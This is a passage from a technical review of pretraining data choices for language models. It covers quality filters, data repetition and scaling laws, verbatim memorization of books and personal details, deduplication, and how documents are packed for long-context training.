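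Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the difference. They chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the relevant documents from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse on questions about common facts than one trained on the full corpus. The two models differed little on rare facts because both did badly, so an ablation at this size would fail to detect even the deletion of every document relevant to those facts.

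These deletions targeted particular facts and did not depend on quality scores. A quality filter may make some facts more frequent in the training text and others less so. Suppose the filter keeps a fraction $k$ of all documents and a fraction $r$ of those that mention a fact. If documents are of similar length, the fact's frequency changes from $f$ to

$$f' = f\,\frac{r}{k}.$$

In Lucy and colleagues' test, keeping only the top tenth of pages would make news and media pages 2.7 times as frequent, and removing the bottom tenth would make home inspectors' pages about a quarter less frequent. A stricter filter that kept 10 per cent of all documents but only 2 per cent of those on some subject would make facts found only in those documents five times rarer. A model would then have to be about four times larger to learn those facts, if the threshold that Gu and colleagues measured for invented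 biographies applied.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that the same facts tended to be common or rare across five corpora built in different ways, including Wikipedia and a collection of pages popular on Reddit, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This is a reason to expect smaller effects. But the comparison covered quiz questions, which mostly concern well-documented subjects, and left out facts that the corpora did not mention at all. None of these studies counted facts before and after a quality filter and then trained large models on both versions.

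### The variety of a model's writing

If a filter removes unusual styles, the model's writing may become more uniform. Researchers can measure variety in the corpus or in the model's output. Longpre and colleagues measured it in the corpus using the type-token ratio, which is the number of different tokens divided by the total number.

For the output, researchers usually sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them. One common measure is

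$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

Distinct-2 is the fraction of two-word sequences in a set of answers that are different, so if five answers contain 400 such sequences and 300 are different, the score is 0.75. Other measures average the distances between pairs of answer embeddings, which captures differences in meaning as well as wording. Garbled text can raise both kinds of score, so researchers must also check the quality of the answers.

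Neither kind of measure identifies which styles are missing. Five answers can differ in wording and content and still all read like a textbook. A more direct test is to measure the model's loss on unseen poems, dialogue or dialect, or to ask it to write in a particular style and have readers judge the result.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) provides direct evidence that post-training reduces variety. It followed 13 Olmo 3 models through successive stages of post-training, using four measures of variety and 15 tasks. In the models trained to reason at length, variety fell more during supervised fine-tuning, which used a narrow set of worked solutions, while in the ordinary assistants it fell more during preference training. The study used existing Olmo 3 models, so it did not compare pretraining corpora.

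The evidence that filtering makes answers less varied is much weaker. Studies of documents show that filters remove some styles, and the loss measurements show that models become worse at predicting some of the text. But none of the filtering studies discussed here measured the variety of answers after post-training. To separate the effects of filtering and post-training, researchers could pretrain models on filtered and unfiltered text, give them the same post-training, and measure variety after each stage. For now, a uniform style in a finished assistant is not good evidence that a filter caused it.

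### The case for filtering

Defenders of filtering argue that it mainly removes noise. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that even a trusted reference set contains poor documents, which tend to resemble noisy web text. A filter that selects against such text may therefore raise benchmark scores even as the loss on the full reference set gets worse. In some of their experiments, models trained on filtered web text did better than models trained on the reference set.

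The benchmark gains also recur across studies. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens and found that its filter did significantly better than random selection on eight common tasks. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) studied German, where text is scarcer and strict filtering might do more harm. It found that small, high-quality subsets repeated several times consistently did better than a single pass over larger, less filtered mixtures. The filter used explicit criteria, such as coherence, factual density and clarity of explanation, and the study argues that these are not specific to German. The next section discusses how long this advantage lasts as repetition increases.

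Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether classifier scores measure quality in a stricter sense. If they did, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict low-scoring text better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this effect when they mixed clean documents with deliberately corrupted ones, but not when they grouped web pages by classifier score. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject. The filter therefore removes some text because its style or subject differs, along with some noise.

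Small models can help developers tell which genres and styles a filter affects. The rise in loss on part of the reference set was visible at 350 million parameters, and developers could run the same test on fiction, dialogue or dialect before choosing a filter. Developers can also add back what the filter removes. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, the best results came from combining the classifier's selection with code chosen separately for variety.

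## Filters that win short training runs and lose long ones

A strict filter can leave too little text for a long training run, but a short ablation cannot detect this problem because it uses only a small part of the corpus. The target model may have to repeat the filtered corpus many times. It learns less from each pass (epoch) than from the one before, and eventually it might learn more from the lower-quality text that the filter removed.

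### The same two filters at two training lengths

Suppose a strict filter keeps 1 trillion tokens from a pool of 10 trillion, and a loose one keeps 5 trillion. An ablation that trains on 100 billion tokens repeats no data from either corpus, and the strict filter probably wins because its text is better on average. The target model will train on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 15 passes over the strict corpus or three over the loose one.

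Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, give a formula for what the repeats are worth. They trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. The formula converts a run with repeats into the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats (epochs minus one). The constant $R^{*}$ sets how slowly repeats lose their value. A fit to 182 training runs gave $R^{*} \approx 15.39$, so each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

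For the 15-trillion-token run, in trillions of tokens, the strict and loose corpora give

$$D'_{\text{strict}} = 1 + 15.39\left(1 - e^{-14/15.39}\right) \approx 10.2,$$

$$D'_{\text{loose}} = 5 + 5 \times 15.39\left(1 - e^{-2/15.39}\right) \approx 14.4.$$

The gap depends on the training length:

| Training length (trillion tokens) | Strict corpus, fresh equivalent | Loose corpus, fresh equivalent | Loose divided by strict |
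|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 1.41 |
| 60 | 16.1 | 44.3 | 2.76 |

The formula measures only the quantity of text and leaves out the higher quality of the strict filter's text. If better text multiplies the value of every token by the same factor, the strict corpus is still the better choice at 15 trillion tokens as long as one of its tokens is worth more than 1.41 tokens of the loose corpus. That threshold may not be hard to meet, because the loose corpus's extra 4.2 trillion effective tokens would lower the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by only about 0.004, or 0.2 per cent, according to the loss curve that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted.

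The constant is also quoted more precisely than it is known. The full law discounts surplus parameters as well as repeated data. A version that discounts only the data fits somewhat worse and gives $R^{*} \approx 2.9$. The strict corpus would then be equivalent to 3.9 trillion fresh tokens and the loose one to 12.2 trillion. In both versions, repeating data never does harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the law without the outlying runs in which it did.

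### Early evidence for a reversal

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that filtered data beat unfiltered data in short training runs but lost in long ones. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, they used a common filter to keep the 10 per cent whose captions best fit the images. After training on 128 million examples, including repeats, models trained on the filtered data had 7.5 per cent higher average accuracy on 18 tasks than models trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, the whole pool gave better results. By then, the models trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times, while those trained on the whole pool had seen each pair three or four times.

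The same happened with other filtering thresholds. In runs of 32 million examples, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent worked best and keeping 40 per cent worked worst, but the order reversed at 640 million. Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers cannot choose a filter without knowing how much compute they will use. They note that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool, because CLIP compares each pair with many others and so has disproportionately more to learn from as the pool grows.

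*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same problem for language models. The NVIDIA team built a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, with 4.4 trillion of unique web text and 1.9 trillion rewritten by a language model, and selected a high-quality subset of 1.1 trillion tokens. To compare the full corpus and the subset with DCLM, they trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, with 73 per cent from the corpus under test and the rest from a fixed mixture. They evaluated the models on benchmarks including MMLU, a broad test of exam questions.

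| Corpus | Unique web tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The subset clearly did better in the short runs, but for a run of 15 trillion tokens Su and colleagues used a weighted version of the full corpus, which supplied 7.2 trillion of the tokens. The resulting model scored 70.3 on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 65.3. On the ten tests together, the difference was only half a point.

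This does not show that the looser selection was better for the long run, because Llama's training differed in many ways and Su and colleagues did not train a model on the subset for 15 trillion tokens. Drawing 7.2 trillion tokens from the subset would have taken about 6.5 epochs. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those tokens would have been equivalent to about 6.2 trillion fresh ones, so the subset might still have produced the better model.

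### Model size and repetition

More recent work shows that the best filter can change even when no text is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC by their similarity to benchmark questions. As training compute grew from $10^{20}$ to $10^{23}$ operations, the best share to keep rose from 3 to 30 per cent. These single-pass runs increased model size and training length together. When only the training length grew, the shift was much more gradual. The increase in model size therefore seems to account for much of the change, perhaps because larger models can learn from noisier text that smaller models cannot use.

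*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found a similar dependence on size when models did repeat their data. The experiments applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version for many epochs. Models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, reached a lower loss with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version, and larger models did so earlier. A 15-million-parameter model still did worse with the unfiltered sample than with four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs of the sample.

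The study estimates that training on all of Common Crawl might overtake training on RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 300,000 times the estimated pretraining compute of Reflection AI's model, so training without a filter is not practical for now. A moderate filter could overtake a strict one with much less compute, but the estimate does not cover that comparison.

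There is also good evidence for strict filters. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten epochs of the strictly filtered DCLM corpus beat one epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, at several compute budgets. DCLM won only when they raised the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and limits overfitting. A 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens averaged 0.550 across 22 tasks after one epoch of DCLM data. Training on the same number of tokens from ten epochs of a smaller sample lowered the score to 0.489, but doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523. An ablation with default settings could therefore make a strict filter look worse than it would with a better-chosen weight decay. Fang and colleagues still expect a looser corpus, repeated a few times, to win when data is much scarcer than compute.

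In September 2026, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how the cost of repetition depends on model size. They compared repeated runs with runs on the same number of fresh tokens. The increase in loss, in bits per byte of text, was approximately

$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\left(\frac{R N}{U}\right)^{1.07},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $R$ and $U$ have the same meaning as before. Applied to the strict corpus in the example, the formula gives an increase of about 0.002 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.029 for one with 100 billion. For the loose corpus, the increase stays below 0.001 even at 100 billion. These are rough extrapolations, because the models behind the formula had at most 361 million parameters and trained without weight decay.

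Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives the same number of effective tokens regardless of model size. It also implies that extra epochs never make a model worse than one epoch would. But about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's multi-epoch runs that had a one-epoch run for comparison ended up worse. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. This fits the reversal between 35 and 80 million parameters described earlier.

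Other recent scaling laws, such as those in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) and *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), also add a penalty for overfitting. At high compute, Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues put more of the extra compute into epochs. *InfoLaw* (2026) also accounts for text quality. It predicts that better text helps more at first, but that with enough repetition its benefit falls towards that of unseen, poorer text.

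Text quality can also change the shape of the loss curve. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and fitted a curve to each version. The curves often crossed, so the best version at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one. They recommend comparing whole curves instead of single small experiments. In DataDecide, however, fitted curves had no advantage over single small experiments.

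### Looser filters and rewritten text

Loosening the filter is the simplest way to avoid heavy repetition, but the model then trains partly on weaker documents. Developers can compromise by repeating the best documents more often than the rest. Fang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens. With 3.8 trillion tokens to choose from, they got the best results by using each top-ranked document once. With only 280 billion, they did better by including a wider range of documents and repeating the best ones. The right weighting therefore also depends on how much text is available for the planned run.

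Rewriting documents is another way to avoid exact repeats. For Nemotron-CC, a 12-billion-parameter model turned high-quality documents into question-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts, and rewrote low-quality ones in the style of Wikipedia. Su and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. One was trained on eight passes over the high-quality documents, and the other on four passes, with rewritten text replacing the other four. The rewritten text raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7, but MMLU hardly changed.

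The gain may come from the question-answer format, which resembles the tests, as well as from the new wording. Rewriting cannot restore facts and subjects that a filter has removed from the source text. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten passages were accurate, and acknowledge that rewriting may lose some variety of content. Ardalani and colleagues found that a mix of rewritten and natural text worked better than either alone, but the best proportion changed with compute. A short ablation could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong mixture.

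### Ablations that match the planned repetition

Developers can also make the ablation repeat its data as often as the target run will. They do this by shrinking the corpora along with the model. For a target model with 100 billion parameters, the example would look like this:

| | Target run | Usual ablation | Matched ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
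| Strict corpus | 1 trillion tokens, 15 epochs | 100 billion tokens, 1 epoch | 10 billion tokens, 15 epochs |
| Loose corpus | 5 trillion tokens, 3 epochs | 100 billion tokens, 1 epoch | 50 billion tokens, 3 epochs |
| Training length | 15 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 150 billion tokens |

The matched ablation keeps the number of epochs and the number of unique tokens per parameter the same as in the target run, and it uses only 50% more compute than the usual ablation. Chai and Xiong's results support this design. When they gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5.

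Muennighoff and colleagues ran an early test of filtering with repeated data, using 4.2-billion-parameter models trained on 84 billion tokens. One filter kept the quarter of the text that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia. It improved performance on 19 language tasks even though the models trained on the remaining text almost twice. Strict deduplication left so little text that the models trained on it four times, and it brought no improvement.

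Even with matched repetition, a small proxy may favour a filter that is too strict, as the smallest models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* did, because it lacks the larger model's ability to learn from poor text. The shrunken corpora also contain far fewer documents about any rare subject. Held-out loss, which most of these studies measure, does not show whether a model has memorized the repeated documents. Developers need to tune weight decay separately for each arm, and they should spread the repeats out as the target run will. In Chai and Xiong's tests, repeating each portion of the corpus many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through all of it once per epoch.

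Random sampling can also hide repetition already in a corpus. About 80 per cent of DCLM consists of near-copies, but a small random sample rarely includes several copies of the same document. Fang and colleagues compared a random sample with one that kept or dropped each group of near-copies as a whole. Training on the random sample gave an average score of 44.4 on 22 tasks, and training on the grouped sample gave 34.1. An ablation on a small random sample would therefore test data with less repetition than the target model's training corpus.

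## Verbatim memorization in larger models

Language models sometimes recite passages from their training data word for word. This can expose private information or reproduce copyrighted text, and if the passage comes from a benchmark, the model may score well by reciting the answers. Larger models recite more than smaller ones, and models of all sizes recite often-repeated text more readily than text that appears once. A small ablation can miss memorization both because its model is small and because its sample of the corpus contains fewer copies of repeated text.

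### How researchers test for memorization

Researchers usually count a passage as memorized if a model, given the beginning, reproduces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the corpus contains a $k$-token string $p$ followed by $s$, and the model outputs exactly $s$ when prompted with $p$. The output must come from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.

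This test gives only a yes or a no, and a single wrong token makes it fail. But many applications draw each token at random according to its probability, so a passage that fails the test may still come out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate how probable the exact continuation is. For a passage $z$ whose first $a$ tokens are the prompt and whose next $j$ tokens are the target, this is

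$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 49 of the 50 target tokens. At the remaining position, it gives 0.45 to the right token and 0.5 to a wrong one. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, so the passage counts as not memorized. Yet $p_z$ is about 0.27, and a user who repeated the prompt would get the exact passage about once in four attempts.

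Cooper and colleagues use 50 tokens for the prompt and 50 for the target, and count a passage as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is strict, since it requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. They checked the test on a novel published after the models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a $p_z$ as high as $10^{-13}$ per cent.

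Both tests still miss copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted near-exact continuations of passages from *The Great Gatsby*. The number of extractable passages rose from 240 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 535 in the next and 4,324 in the largest, with 70 billion parameters. For passages extractable only from the largest model, the exact wording typically made up 13 per cent of the total probability, so an exact test would have missed much of the increase. On Wikipedia articles, however, the share of exact wording rose slightly with model size.

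### Model size, duplication and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, their training corpus. They drew 1,000 passages from each of many levels of duplication, up to about 900 copies, because a random sample of 50,000 would contain hardly any passages with hundreds of copies.

In this sample, every tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. Longer prompts made more passages extractable. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent after a 450-token one.

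To check that larger models were not simply better at guessing predictable text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports their conclusion with data that has no statistical structure to learn. Larger models memorized even this data faster, and the total amount they could memorize grew in proportion to their number of parameters.

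The effect of model size on memorization varies between model families. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlapped with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter version memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the difference in training text was responsible.

### Predicting which passages a large model will memorize

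A developer may want to know whether the target model will reproduce a particular set of medical records, not just how much it memorizes on average. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth et al., 2023) tested whether small models can be used to predict this. It used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order, and counted a passage as memorized if a model prompted with 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly.

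Let $S$ be the set of passages that a small model memorized and $L$ the set that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

| Small model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 |

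For every 1,000 passages that the largest model memorized, the 70-million-parameter model memorized 197 of the same ones and about nine others. If a small model recites a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but a small model's failure to recite a passage is poor evidence that the large one won't. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which takes about 12 per cent of the large model's computation, failed to memorize 446 of the 1,000.

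Checkpoints from early in the large model's own training also predicted its final memorization poorly. After about a sixth of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the early passages that it could recite at the end. That share reached 91.6 per cent only after about 86 per cent of training. Biderman and colleagues recommend training the smallest suitable model for longer and placing sensitive text early in its run, but only for budgets above about 1 per cent of the target model's. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, still lists this kind of prediction as an open problem.

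### Inserting passages on purpose

In existing models, the effect of repetition is hard to separate from that of the text itself, because often-repeated passages may also be simpler. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly choosing which passages to insert into the training data and how often. They trained eight models, one standard and one with the inserted passages for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens of DCLM).

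The insertions included extracts from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court cases, chats and benchmark questions. Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some of the smaller sets used fewer levels. To keep these counts accurate, the researchers first removed 7,540 documents that matched the passages. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

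The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at the same number of copies, and their memorization was measurable with fewer copies. Training on the larger corpus weakened memorization on nearly all the tests for the same number of copies. Sixteen copies is one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei, Godbole and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it alongside deduplication.

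Memorization also depended on when a passage appeared in training. In 1-billion-parameter models, memorization of passages seen only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while those seen only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread over the whole run. This complicates the advice to put sensitive text early in a test run, because the model may forget it before the test.

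Whether memorization was detected could depend on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data than on passages it had not seen. An exact-match test showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. With 16 copies, the same model could supply missing details from the biographies with nearly 100 per cent accuracy if the prompt contained most of the other details. Accuracy was much lower if the prompt contained only the person's name.

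Wei, Godbole and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the models trained with the insertions. A developer comparing only general benchmark scores would therefore have had no reason to suspect that one model of each pair had memorized personal details. Inserted benchmark questions could also make a corpus look better, since a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests.

### Whole books behind a low average

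Cooper and colleagues applied their probability test to 14 openly available models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They tested a 100-token passage starting every ten characters in each book, then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted continuation. The following table gives this share for two books and three models that were trained on Books3.

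| Model | *Harry Potter*, $p_z$ at least 1 per cent | *Harry Potter*, at least 50 per cent | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6 per cent on random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. One fully memorized book of average length adds only about 0.0005 percentage points to the rate for the whole collection, so a test on random passages cannot reveal it. Cooper and colleagues used the model to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and supplying only the chapter headings along the way.

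Most of the books showed little or no memorization in most of the models, at least with 50-token prompts. Longer prompts revealed more memorization of some books. The extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

The two Llama models in the table are almost equally large, so model size cannot explain the difference between them. Llama 3.1 trained on a much larger corpus, so dilution alone would predict that it would memorize less, but that corpus may also have held more copies of popular books. These comparisons show how much finished models can memorize, while Hubble gives better evidence about the causes.

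### What a random sample leaves out

Suppose a passage appears 100 times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and a developer runs an ablation on a random sample of 30 billion. The expected number of copies in the sample is

$$100 \times \frac{30 \times 10^{9}}{15 \times 10^{12}} = 0.2.$$

If the 100 copies of a passage are scattered independently, the sample has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the corpus held 10,000 such passages, about 8,200 would be missing from the sample, 1,600 would appear once, 160 twice and about 12 three or more times. No model can memorize a passage it never sees, so the ablation cannot measure the effect of 100 copies, and using a larger model on the same sample would not help.

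Developers can instead insert test passages, but they have to choose whether to match the full corpus in number of copies or in frequency. Putting all 100 copies in a 30-billion-token run would make the passage 500 times as frequent, which would probably exaggerate memorization. Keeping the original frequency would again leave only 0.2 copies. A better experiment would vary the number of copies, the training length and the model size, then extrapolate. The extrapolation would be large, because the example's corpus is 30 times as large as Hubble's largest.

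Such tests do not always require extra training runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run by changing 1.8 per cent of a 210-billion-token corpus. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 55.2 per cent on a set of held-out benchmark questions, while the same model trained without the experiments scored 55.5. One experiment inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Four copies raised accuracy on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The effect increased with model size from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

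Measuring partial overlap with the training text can also help when models rarely recite it exactly. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a version in which models learn to fill gaps in a text. At 1 billion parameters, models recited too few passages exactly for a stable comparison, so the study measured how much their continuations overlapped with the original. By this measure, the difference between the two training methods followed the same pattern as at 3 billion parameters. Researchers may therefore be able to use small models to tell which of two training methods, and perhaps which of two corpora, leads to more memorization, even though small models can't reveal every passage at risk.

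### What deduplication removes and what it leaves

Since repetition drives memorization, developers rely on deduplication to reduce it. The pipeline that Reflection AI describes has three stages:

1. The developers compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document's content and remove exact copies, which have the same fingerprint.
2. They break each remaining document into short overlapping sequences of tokens and compress these into a signature with a method called MinHash. Documents with similar signatures become candidates for removal.
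3. They count how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one candidate into the other. If the pair is similar enough, they remove the document from the less preferred source or the one of lower quality.

*K2-V2* (2025) reports that exact matching removed about 17 per cent of the documents in one corpus. The near-copies left for the next stage included large groups of templated text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, and pages that differed only in minor formatting.

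MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap as a whole. If $A$ and $B$ are their sets of short sequences, the similarity is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose two pages of 2,000 tokens quote the same 100-token passage and share nothing else. They have 96 of their 3,896 distinct five-token sequences in common, so their similarity is about 0.025 and the pipeline keeps both pages. If a thousand different pages quote the passage, all thousand copies may survive. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that removing whole documents cannot easily eliminate repeated quotations, code and web templates without losing valuable text around them.

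Deleting repeated strings inside documents reduces memorization more, but does not eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4 with and without such deletion. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, deletion reduced the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because it missed some variants. *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate that an inexact copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74 per cent of the test texts word for word, although none had appeared in its corpus in that exact form.

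Repeating a deduplicated corpus also reintroduces duplication. In the earlier example of a strict filter and 15 passes, a passage with six remaining copies would appear 90 times during training.

### Memorization and rare knowledge

Some memorization is useful because a model cannot work out facts such as a person's birthplace from general rules. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites Vitaly Feldman's argument that memorizing rare examples may even be necessary for the best performance. If a kind of example appears only once in the training data, the model has too little evidence for a general rule, but remembering that example can help with similar ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model may combine several rare examples to handle a case it has never seen.

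Memorization does not always lead to broader learning. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that larger Pythia models memorized new statements faster than smaller ones but were slower to extend a property correctly to related categories. Hubble models trained on WinoGrande questions in one format did worse on the same questions in another format than on unseen questions.

A model can also remember rare facts without reciting the original wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Varied wording can therefore teach facts well, so removing repeated text does not protect private information that appears in many different forms. However,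 models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the questions. Developers who remove repeated text need to test factual recall with newly worded questions as well as recitation with the original passages.

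## Long documents and the ability to use long inputs

A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually pretrain with a short window and lengthen it near the end. Their data ablations also use the short window, and therefore cannot show whether a corpus helps a model use a whole book or a program spread over many files.

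### How documents fit into a window

Training sequences are usually made by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into lengths that fill the context window. This splits many documents that would have fitted in a single sequence. Best-fit packing, described in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), splits only documents longer than the window, then puts each whole document or piece into the fullest sequence that still has room for it. On a web corpus with a 2,048-token window, this produced only 0.0024 per cent more sequences than the usual method.

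Packing must split any document longer than the window. With a 4,096-token window, a code repository of 60,000 tokens becomes 14 full pieces and one of 2,656 tokens. Suppose the code defines a function at token 3,000 and calls it at token 50,000. The definition is in the first piece and the call is in the thirteenth, so they never appear in the same training sequence. Only about 7 per cent of all token pairs in the repository share a piece.

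Suppose one arm of an ablation contains the whole repository, and the other contains the 15 pieces as separate documents in random order. Both models train on essentially the same sequences, so any difference in their scores would be due to chance, even though the second corpus has lost every link between distant parts of the repository. A larger proxy model or a longer run would not change this.

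Books have the same problem. Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings has about 283,000 tokens, so an 8,192-token window splits it into 35 fragments.

### How developers extend the window

To lengthen the window, developers change how the model represents positions and then continue pretraining on longer sequences. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that depends on the token's position. At position $m$, the angle for pair $i$ is

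$$\phi_i(m) = m\, b^{-2i/d},$$

where $b$ is a constant called the base and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the part of the model that compares tokens. A larger base slows the rotation, so distant tokens produce angles closer to those the model met in short sequences. For an extension to 128K tokens (K stands for 1,024), *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) raised the base from 500,000 to 5 million and trained on a further 2.1 billion tokens.

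This stage needs documents that fill the longer window, though they usually make up only part of the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues extended Olmo 3 from 8K to 64K and took their long documents from scientific PDFs. The 7-billion-parameter model received 50 billion tokens:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality, mostly short text from midtraining | 33.0 | 66 |
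| PDFs of 8K to 32K tokens | 4.1 | 8 |
| PDFs of 32K to 64K tokens | 4.8 | 10 |
| PDFs of 32K to 64K tokens with added exercises | 8.0 | 16 |

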